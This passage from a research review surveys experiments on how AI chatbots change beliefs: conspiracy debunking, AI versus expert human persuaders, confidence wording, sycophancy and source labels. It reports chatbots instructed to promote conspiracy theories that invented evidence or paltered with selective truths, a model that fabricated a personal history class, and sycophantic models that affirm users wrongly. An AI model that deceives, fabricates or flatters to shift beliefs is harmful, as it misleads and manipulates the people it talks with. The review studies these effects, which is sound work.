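Only the last group differed clearly from the first. Without evidence, the model still said the theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think about the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other groups. Because the instruction removed facts, sources and logic and also added stories, the experiment cannot show which change mattered most. The stories probably did not make the model much less persuasive, because its use of them was not significantly related to how much belief fell.

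The second row of the table covers a model instructed to inform readers rather than persuade them. It presented similar counterevidence but did much less to build rapport, and belief fell about as much as it did when the model was told to persuade. One would expect this result if readers respond to reasons.

The effect of the short replies is harder to explain by the number of claims alone. These replies contained half as many words and a third fewer claims (17.7 per conversation, compared with 26.2). At 0.3 points per claim, having 8.5 fewer claims should have weakened the effect by about 2.6 points. Instead, the effect was an estimated 2.7 points larger, with an interval from −1.5 to 6.9. The figure of 0.3 comes from British policy debates and may not apply to conspiracy theories, but the result suggests that the relevance of evidence matters more than its quantity. The experiment could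 reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so smaller effects of length, rapport or aim remain possible.

In a second experiment, Costello and colleagues replaced the conversation with one message that addressed the participant's own reasons. That message had an estimated 79 percent of the full conversation's effect, so most of the effect did not require back and forth.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

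If AI persuades by supplying information, it should have an advantage over people, who type more slowly and know less. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. The first three experiments concerned ten British policy positions. Participants chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader without being told which, and the AI had instructions to use facts. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

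The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human persuaders. They held a four-round tournament for 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The third group was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically tried to persuade people in about 10,000 conversations over their careers. The best persuaders in these groups could win up to £1,000.

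| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead is calculated from the AI's result in the same experiment as the coached debaters, while the others use the AI's average across three experiments. Within that same experiment, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before they were coached. Across the first two experiments, the highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to different groups of humans.

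Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They used a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more claims, but their gain of 1.0 point was too small to distinguish from chance.

Making the AI's messages shorter and slower had a much larger effect. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points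 on a 100-point scale. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points, and the AI seemed more human.

The contest favoured fast typists in some ways, because nobody could paste in prepared text and human persuaders could not start typing until the other person had replied. The results also do not show how AI would compare with people who speak face to face, or with a persuader the reader already knows and trusts.

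### Interpreting the claim counts

Across 13 groups of persuaders in the first two experiments, human and AI, the average number of claims closely tracked the persuasion effect. A line fitted to the 13 points accounts for 89 percent of the variation between them (R² = 0.89). The fit was just as good among the humans alone and among the AI versions alone. After Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, AI had no clear advantage. Word choice did not explain AI's lead, since AI used fewer words that signal conviction than the humans did.

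This close fit does not prove that extra claims cause extra persuasion, because the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims. A debater who knows more facts about a policy may also choose better arguments. The researchers did randomly assign limits on length and speed, but those limits changed the number of words, the waiting time and the number of claims together. When they included both words and claims in one statistical model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion, which is useful but still correlational evidence.

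The coached debaters' persuasiveness is also hard to explain by the number of claims alone. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies that they ended up making only four or five in each. Yet they were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made about 12. Each of their claims was apparently more persuasive, perhaps because they chose or presented them better.

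Counting only accurate claims gave a lower R-squared of 0.75. This suggests that inaccurate claims also contribute to persuasion, although with 13 data points, a few groups could easily account for the gap between the two figures. Participants were bad at spotting inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

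Hackenburg and colleagues leave open three explanations of why messages with more claims tend to be more persuasive. Each claim may strengthen the case a little. A longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular reader finds convincing. Or readers may take the peripheral route and treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

Messages with many claims might persuade because readers take the number of claims as a cue, or because a longer list is more likely to include the right argument for a given reader. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the number and quality of claims independently. Adding weak claims should make a message more persuasive if the first explanation is correct, and one well-chosen argument should do almost as well as a long list if the second is. The success of short replies and single tailored messages against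 conspiracy theories fits the second explanation, but nobody has yet compared them with longer messages that ignore the reader's reasons.

Long, fast messages may also leave people less time to counterargue, which means to think of or voice objections to a message they disagree with. Opinions that people form without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner. If so, opinion changes caused by AI should fade faster than those caused by humans.

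### How long the change lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the three policy experiments again after 5 to 10 months, and 2,782 of them re-rated the positions. The effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. Since 14 percent of AI's effect remained, compared with 5 percent of the humans' effect, there was no sign that AI's effects faded faster. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but they found no difference in how many people returned from the AI and human groups.

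Effects looked more durable in studies that measured them sooner. In the 2025 experiments on British policy, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the elections, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that about a third remained after more than a month. A single political conversation thus seems to lose most of its effect within weeks and nearly all of it within a year.

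Conspiracy beliefs may be an exception. Costello and colleagues cite their 2024 experiments, in which the reduction in belief persisted for two months without substantive change. The difference might arise because people constantly hear new arguments about immigration or taxes, while few hear new arguments that the moon landing was fake. No study has compared political and conspiracy beliefs under the same conditions and over the same period.

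### False claims and selected truths

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the truth itself gives a persuader an advantage. Debunking experiments cannot show this, because the chatbot always argues for the accurate side. The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. In three of the four studies, the chatbot was allowed to make up evidence.

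In the first study, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it promoted the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it, a difference in size that was not statistically significant. Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. On average, then, the chatbot was not clearly more persuasive when it argued for the truth, but large changes in belief were more common in the accurate direction. In the first study, 16 percent of participants moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it promoted it.

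The chatbot did not lose people's trust by misleading them. General trust in AI rose in both groups of the first study, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after false persuasion and 0.37 after debunking. Participants also saw the misleading chatbot as more collaborative, its arguments as stronger and its information as newer. The researchers suggest that one reason it seemed more collaborative is that participants had named theories they found partly credible, so a chatbot that promoted one was agreeing with them.

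The new beliefs were easy to correct, at least straight away. The researchers told participants about the deception, and a second chatbot then rebutted the false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its original level.

In the third study, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model then raised belief by only 4.6 points when promoting the theory, but lowered it by 11.0 points when debunking it, nearly the same as before. It declined to promote the theory in about 15 percent of conversations and sometimes argued against it instead, but promotion was also weaker in the conversations where it complied. The comparison between promoting and debunking rests on random assignment within the study. The comparison with the earlier studies is less secure, because the researchers recruited those participants separately and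 they were about 11 years older on average.

Accurate claims can still mislead. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promotion raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two studies and by 5.1 points in the third. A chatbot can mention a real government secret but leave out the context that makes it irrelevant. The researchers call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression, so checking each statement separately would reveal little wrong.

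The fourth study compared newer models from four companies, which were again allowed to make up evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. Of these three, Claude had the largest effect but the smallest share of false claims, at 41 percent, compared with 82 percent for Grok and 89 percent for Gemini. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14.0 points, so readers' beliefs moved in the direction the text argued rather than the direction the model was instructed to argue.

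### From agreement to action

Facts are the best-supported explanation for changes in opinion, but they explain action much less well. In their petition experiments with 14,779 British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues counted a signature only if the participant entered a name and email address on a real petition. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. In the first study, they also raised donations to the organization behind the petition by about 8 pence.

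The effects on attitude and on signing were uncorrelated across versions of the chatbot. In the first study, for example, instructing the chatbot to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but produced about 12 extra signatures per hundred people, compared with 13 for the others. In the second study, the same instruction increased signing by 16.2 percentage points, the smallest increase among the eight strategies. Supplying facts therefore led more people to sign, but had no advantage over other approaches.

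One reason may be that opinion and action changed in different people. Attitudes moved mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already supported it. Someone may already want to protect trees but never have signed a petition. Lin and colleagues found a similar division in the 2024 American presidential election. Chatbots arguing for a candidate changed preferences mostly among the opponent's supporters, and raised the stated likelihood of voting by 2 to 3 points among the candidate's own supporters.

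If information about the issue is not what makes people act, asking for action directly might work better. When the model helped participants plan when, where and how they would sign, signing rose by 21.2 points. When it led them from shared values to an explicit pledge, signing rose by 20.6 points. A prompt that let the model combine every strategy had the largest effect, at 23.7 points. The differences between these strategies were small, and all of them involved several minutes of conversation about a cause shortly before an invitation to sign, while the control group discussed something unrelated.

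Raising the subject at the right moment may therefore account for much of the effect. People may also sign because they feel awkward refusing a friendly partner they have just agreed with several times. Testing this would require a control group that had an equally long, neutral conversation about the same petition. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to using AI this way may be getting people to talk to it at all.

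Experiments on conspiracy theories show another gap between belief and action. In their fourth study, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and say how likely they would be to share it. Averaged over the four models, debunking raised the share who would post against the theory by 22.2 percentage points. When the models were told to promote the theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by less than 9 points for Claude, Grok and Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. For GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, the share fell by 20.8 points. Debunking had the larger effect on sharing even among people whose private belief had not moved in the chatbot's direction. People may be more careful about what they say in public, although nobody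 in this study posted anything.

In the last experiment of the contest between AI and humans, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

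Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to share concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. So information may move people to act when it concerns the results of the action instead of the importance of the cause. The researchers tested only one strategy, so the experiment cannot confirm this. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about, with the largest gap for helping them plan the donation. However, people who have just given money may rate everything about the conversation more highly. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

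## Experiments that vary how the text sounds

Readers who cannot check a chatbot's facts will still notice how sure it sounds, how much it writes, how friendly it is and whether it takes their side. Any of these features could influence them without giving them a reason to change their minds. The features are hard to test separately from content, because a model instructed to sound unsure, or to agree with the user, usually also says different things. How much each experiment shows about their effects therefore depends on how well it kept the information the same while changing the wording.

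### Stated confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans 40 questions each, with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Some questions were trivia, and others were multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, on which people without training do little better than guessing.

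For 179 of the participants, the researchers told the model to say that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. Participants' confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty for all three models. At each step the Bayes factor was above 100, meaning that the data were more than 100 times as likely if the wording made a difference as if it made none.

The instruction sometimes changed the argument as well as the tone. In one question, a moving cart hits a second cart and sticks to it, so both then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, GPT-3.5 argued that the carts might be moving in different directions. That argument is bad, but it still gives readers a reason to doubt the answer beyond the unsure tone. Some versions avoided this problem by giving only the answer and the level of certainty, in about nine words.

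A hedge is also informative if it reflects how likely the answer is to be right. The model calculates a probability for its answer, but users do not normally see it. Steyvers and colleagues compared how well that probability and readers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were chosen at random, the model's probability was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 percent of the time. Readers of ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only 59 or 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

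The researchers then kept only the ratings in which the stated certainty happened to match the model's probability. In this subset, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Trusting "I am not sure" less than "I am sure" is therefore sensible, as long as the model's wording matches its probability. Readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, perhaps because they knew too little to answer well on their own when they doubted the model.

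### Do words of conviction explain AI's lead?

AI often persuades better than people do, perhaps because readers trust answers that sound certain. Two studies tested this idea by counting words and reached different conclusions.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Most also chatted with a partner who argued for one option, sometimes the wrong one. The partner was either the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned money for persuading the quiz taker. Quiz takers chose their partner's option 67.5 percent of the time when the partner was Claude and 59.9 percent when it was a human. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, the figures were 45.7 and 35.4 percent.

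The researchers counted maximizers (words such as "absolutely" and "totally"), boosters (words such as "very" and "really") and hedges (words such as "maybe" and "probably"). Claude used more maximizers than the humans did, and quiz takers complied more with persuaders who used more of them. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect could have passed through a third variable, maximizers accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's 7.6-point lead.

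Hackenburg and colleagues checked the same three kinds of word in their contest over British policy. AI used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders, and adjusting for all three kinds did not reduce its lead.

| | Quiz (Liu and colleagues) | Policy contest (Hackenburg and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' task | Pick one of two answers | Rate agreement with a policy |
| Human persuaders | Paid online workers | Online workers, tournament winners and elite debaters |
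| Typical amount of AI text | 70 words per question | 294 words per message |
| Maximizers | Claude used more than people | AI used fewer than people |
| Boosters | Claude used fewer than people | AI used fewer than people |
| Hedges | Claude used fewer than people | AI used fewer than people |

The disagreement concerns only maximizers. In the quiz, Claude used about 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than the humans did. It wrote about 700 words over ten questions, so the gap amounts to roughly one extra word such as "totally" per quiz, which is unlikely to have changed many answers by itself. Liu and colleagues warn that maximizers may stand in for some other, unmeasured feature of the model's writing. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 used maximizers more often than Claude but had no significant overall lead over the human persuaders from the first experiment.

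That other feature could be the amount of text. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14. When Liu and colleagues analysed five features of the text together, the amount of text accounted for an estimated 4.8 points of Claude's lead and maximizers for 1.4. Only the maximizer estimate was statistically significant, but the interval for the amount of text ran from −1.4 to 10.9 points, so the amount of text could easily have had the larger influence. The quiz results are therefore compatible with Hackenburg and colleagues' view that AI persuades by supplying more claims.

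Word counts also miss much of what makes a message sound certain. The list of maximizers has only eight words and does not include "definitely". The list of boosters includes "so", "right" and "well", which have many other uses. In one chat, Claude told a quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on the *Endeavour*, that people confuse the ships because he wrote about beagles, and that "i remember studying this in my history of science class". All of this is false, and none of it contains a maximizer. A reader might have believed the message because of its certain tone, its explanation or the invented class.

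Sounding certain may also matter more in a quiz than in a political discussion. A quiz taker who doesn't know the name of Darwin's ship has little to go on except her partner's confidence, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people do use stated confidence on such questions. People discussing taxes or immigration usually have opinions and reasons of their own. Hackenburg and colleagues also told their AI to rely on information, and their debaters may have habitually spoken emphatically. Researchers could settle the matter by randomly adding emphatic words to otherwise identical messages, which neither study did.

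Confident errors seem to reduce a model's later influence. Claude's compliance rate started about 13 points above that of the human persuaders but fell by about one point with each question, mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80 percent sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, and after that, compliance fell from 72.6 to 60.5 percent. With human persuaders, compliance hardly changed after the same experience (60.0 and 59.1 percent).

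This comparison was exploratory, and quiz takers who catch an error may know more than others. But then compliance with human persuaders should have dropped too. Liu and colleagues suggest that readers may also have begun to recognize the models' habits as persuasive tactics, as Friestad and Wright's theory would predict. Claude's side of a conversation contained an average of 5.3 repetitive turns of phrase, as counted by another model, compared with 3.1 for humans.

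### Length and fluency

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones between 24 and 34. Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones (Bayes factor 25), and more confident in answers with short explanations than in the nine-word versions that gave no reasons (Bayes factor above 100).

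The longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, readers of long explanations were more confident in the right one 54 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for readers of the nine-word versions. The data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on this ability as if it had one.

Longer explanations also contain more reasons, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of length. Padding an explanation with sentences that add nothing could do that. But these readers could not tell good reasons from bad ones, and they seem to have treated the presence of a detailed explanation as a sign that the answer was right. The elaboration likelihood model predicts this kind of shortcut for people who cannot evaluate an argument.

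Longer replies had no such advantage when Costello and colleagues told a chatbot to argue briefly against conspiracy theories. Those participants had explained their beliefs in advance, so even a short reply could address something they knew and cared about. Participants answering the trivia and exam questions had no reasons of their own that the model could respond to, and they were rating their confidence in an answer rather than changing a belief they already held. Length may therefore matter most when the reader knows little about the subject.

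Claude was more persuasive than people in the quiz experiment, although its messages were less fluent, meaning harder to read. By a standard formula based on word and sentence length, Claude's messages required about eight years of schooling and the humans' messages between three and four. Liu and colleagues suggest that complex writing may make a persuader seem more expert. They did not vary complexity separately, so their results don't show whether complexity helped Claude or Claude was more persuasive despite it.

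### First-person wording and warmth

Chatbots usually call themselves "I", which may encourage readers to treat them as speakers with knowledge and judgement. Two experiments from 2024 tested small changes to this wording. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This does not prove that "I" made the difference, because two effects of similar size can easily produce one significant result and one non-significant result.

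In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn and colleagues tested 2,165 Americans with a simulated chatbot that called itself either "I" or "the system" and answered in text alone or in text and speech. Participants rated the information as more accurate when they also heard a voice. The word "I" raised accuracy ratings in only one of the situations tested. Both results are about how much participants trusted the information, not whether they changed their opinions.

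Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how the overall manner of an AI reply affects people's judgements. They asked 804 Americans to imagine being one of the people in a quarrel taken from a Reddit forum, whose users had judged that person to be in the wrong. Each participant then read one AI reply that either supported or criticized the person's behaviour. Separately, the researchers varied whether the reply was warm, informal and human-like or neutral and machine-like.

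The warm style had no significant effect on how strongly participants felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Whether replies were supportive or critical made a difference of about two points on a seven-point scale, with an interval extending about 0.3 points either way. The comparison of styles was probably about as precise, so it could have missed an effect of about 0.3 points. Supportive replies raised moral trust, or belief in the AI's integrity, slightly less when they were warm than when they were neutral.

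People in this experiment read a single reply to an imagined problem, so they had little chance to build rapport. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) tested warmth in live conversation. A representative sample of 1,000 British adults spent three to five minutes discussing a topic such as space exploration or higher taxes for the rich with a version of GPT-5. The researchers told the model to be either extroverted or introverted and to argue for or against the proposal.

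Participants rated the extroverted model as warmer (3.42 compared with 3.03 on a five-point scale) and exchanged slightly more messages with it. But the two versions were about equally persuasive. The extroverted model moved opinions towards its side by an average of 0.198 points, and the introverted model by 0.200. Matching the model's personality to the participant's did not help either. Introverted participants trusted the introverted model less than extroverted participants did, perhaps because they had to do more to keep the conversation going.

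The contest run by Hackenburg and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When the AI had to write shorter, slower messages, it seemed more human but persuaded less. Human persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts in 71 percent of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on facts, although the persuaders chose their approach rather than being assigned one.

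These results are evidence against the idea that friendly wording changes opinions by triggering social habits, but they don't rule out other effects of those habits. Participants judged a quarrel or a public policy, and a friendly manner may matter more when a chatbot asks for a favour.

### Agreement

Agreement is the hardest of these features to separate from content. When a chatbot tells a user she was right to walk out on her sister, it is being pleasant, but it is also judging what she did. Someone who asks for advice has reason to take that judgment into account.

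Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which other Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models affirmed the writer's actions in 51 percent of these cases.

The researchers asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot either supported or criticized what they had done. Participants who talked to the supportive version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the critical version. Their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower. These effects were at most about half as large as those among people who had only imagined the conflict.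 The chatbot's influence may be limited because people know far more about their own conflicts than it does.

The difference also appeared in the messages participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. After a critical response, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent after a supportive one. This analysis was exploratory, but it depends less on how participants interpret a scale than the ratings do.

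Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Their figures therefore measure the difference between the effects of a supportive chatbot and a critical one. That difference could come from flattery making people more self-righteous, criticism making them more apologetic, or both.

Supportive replies also contained different information. They were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. A user who had argued with her sister could become more certain that she was right because the chatbot left out her sister's side, even if she ignored its praise.

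Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tried to separate these explanations in three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first reported how much they supported a policy such as gun control and how certain they were of their position. They then talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their beliefs, one instructed to challenge them, or one given neither instruction.

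Conversations with the validating chatbot made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the challenging chatbot had the opposite effect. Rathje and colleagues traced these effects to the one-sided selection of facts. Validation explained how much participants enjoyed the conversation. This suggests that a sycophantic chatbot changes political attitudes mainly through content, and that its pleasant manner makes people want to come back. Repeated conversations could still increase its influence over time by exposing people to more one-sided facts.

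Flattery may affect people's beliefs about themselves more directly, because a compliment is a claim about the person receiving it. In the same experiments, sycophantic chatbots increased people's tendency to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

Users in the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues preferred the supportive chatbot. On seven-point scales, they rated its answers 0.46 points higher in quality and were 0.61 points more willing to use it again. They also trusted its competence and integrity more. Participants often called supportive models "objective" or "fair", even when the models repeated the participants' own views. In another of their experiments, agreement had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. The researchers did not assign those perceptions at random, so people may have called the adviser objective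 because they liked its verdict.

### Feeling persuaded and being persuaded

If people trust a chatbot that agrees with them, they may also think it is persuasive when it hasn't changed their minds. Eder and colleagues measured how persuasive participants found the model and how much their opinions changed. The researchers assigned the model's position at random, so it agreed with some participants and disagreed with others.

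Participants rated the model as more persuasive when it shared their opinion. Their support for a proposal correlated with how persuasive they found the model, at 0.27 when it argued for the proposal and −0.25 when it argued against it. Ratings of trust, competence and warmth followed a similar pattern. But participants who initially disagreed more with the model moved further towards its position, with a correlation of 0.19 when it argued for the proposal and 0.10 when it argued against it.

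Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a person who already strongly supports space exploration cannot move much further in its favour. We would also expect the pattern even if the model persuaded nobody, because people's answers vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose a participant's usual opinion of a proposal is −0.5 on a scale from −2 to 2, but she happens to answer −1 the first time. Her second answer will probably be closer to −0.5 even if the conversation has no effect on her. This drift looks like persuasion if the model argued for the proposal, and like movement away from the model's position if it argued against. The experiment had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic, so it cannot show how much of the movement was drift.

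Hackenburg and colleagues' contest is less open to this objection because it compared people with similar starting opinions who had talked to different persuaders, so any drift should largely cancel out. AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement with the policy and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. Supporters had less room to move, which may explain some of this gap, but the results suggest that AI's advantage is greatest among people who initially disagree most with the policy.

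When people rate a text as persuasive, they may mean that they like its conclusion or that it states their own view well. Training a model on such ratings could therefore make it more agreeable without making it better at changing opinions.

People can also be influenced by a chatbot they see as biased. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, yet talking to the disagreeable ones made their attitudes less extreme and less certain. Their suspicion may still have weakened the effect, but the experiments cannot show by how much, because the chatbots that seemed biased also presented different facts.

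## Experiments that vary who the reader thinks is speaking, and why

Researchers can separate the influence of a source from that of its words by keeping a text the same and changing only what they say about who wrote it. In a live conversation, the text varies because the model responds to what each participant writes, but researchers can give the model the same instructions for every group. Any average difference in opinion between groups then comes from what participants believe about the source, including how that belief changes what they write.

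Asking people who they think they are talking to can't establish whether that belief affects how persuaded they are. In the online debates in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), participants guessed afterwards whether their opponent was a human or an AI. Those who guessed AI had 37 percent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's position, with an interval from 3 to 83 percent. People may be more open to a machine, or those who have changed their minds may prefer to think that a machine persuaded them. The guesses also partly reflect the text, since participants recognized GPT-4 about three times in four.

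### Labels on a written message

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They randomly assigned participants to read that an expert AI model had written the message, to read that a human policy expert had written it, or to see no label.

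Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The rise with the AI label was 1.04 points smaller than with the human label (interval from 2.89 smaller to 0.80 larger) and 0.11 points larger than with no label (interval from 1.73 smaller to 1.96 larger). Both intervals include zero. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

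These intervals still allow for a modest effect. An AI label could reduce a message's influence by up to about 30 percent compared with a human expert's name, or by up to 18 percent compared with no label. The second comparison matters more for laws that require AI labels, because human writing would usually have no label. However, 31 percent of the participants who saw no label already thought that an AI had written the message, so a label would not have changed their belief about who wrote it.

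Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm opinions, and told GPT-4o to rely on evidence and expert endorsement. They suggest that readers may accept such writing from any source, and that an AI label might weaken a personal story more.

Earlier studies often found that people disliked messages labelled as AI-written. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes one in which people rated AI-written vaccination messages above those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) when the sources were hidden, but preferred the CDC's messages when they knew the sources. In another, covered by *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, people judged identical arguments less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one. Both studies measured opinions of the message rather than its influence, but that cannot fully explain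 why their results differ from those of Gallegos and colleagues, whose participants did not rate AI-labelled messages as less accurate.

### Debunking under a human name

Two experiments on conversations about conspiracy theories varied who participants were told they were talking to, and came to different conclusions. In the first, from *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people described either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against it over two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert".

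Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and belief in the other claims fell by about 5. Neither the label nor telling the language model to write more like a human made a significant difference to either result. The researchers report a Bayes factor of more than 500,000 in favour of a statistical model without these variables. That figure overstates the evidence against an effect of the label alone, because the rejected statistical model had six extra terms, for the label, the writing style and their combinations.

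The researchers never explicitly said that the expert was human. In comments at the end, 45 percent of the expert group clearly referred to a human and 21 percent suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people dropped out of the expert group than the AI group (47.5 versus 42.7 percent), but the result also held when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

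*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Its 554 British and American participants had negative attitudes towards the vaccine. The researchers introduced the persuader, Claude Sonnet 4, either as an AI or as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. They added delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make the human identities more believable. A control group discussed their experiences of the fire department.

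Belief fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and by about 12.9 with the human label. The estimated difference was 5.9 points, with an interval from 2.6 to 9.2. Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they expected people to see a machine as more neutral and less of a threat to their autonomy and self-image. Participants instead rated the AI as less neutral and more threatening to both. In a mediation analysis, perceived neutrality accounted for 3.9 points of the human label's advantage. However, participants rated neutrality after the conversation, so some may have rated their partner as neutral because they had changed their minds.

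The difference may be exaggerated because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. These people made up about a third of those who had finished the conversation under a human label, and they may have been harder to persuade. If belief among them had fallen by 7 points, as it did with the AI label, including them would have reduced the gap to about 4 points. If they had not changed their minds at all, the gap would have been less than 2 points, too small for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

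Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be more wary of AI on questions about their own health, and that public opinion of chatbots may have worsened since the earlier experiment. The human roles could also explain the difference. A trainee social worker may seem to have less of an agenda than an unnamed expert, so the result might reflect unusual trust in the humans more than distrust of the AI.

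If attitudes towards AI have shifted, researchers need to know how much AI's influence depends on those attitudes. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, published in Tech Policy Press, points out that persuasion based on AI's reputation for objectivity could weaken as that reputation changes. Anyone, including people spreading false claims, could still use persuasion based on the messages themselves. The researchers' own study found little evidence that AI persuaded people because they knew the source was AI. In both conspiracy experiments, the same model also persuaded people who thought it was human, so its influence did not depend on an AI label.

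### Openness to opposing views

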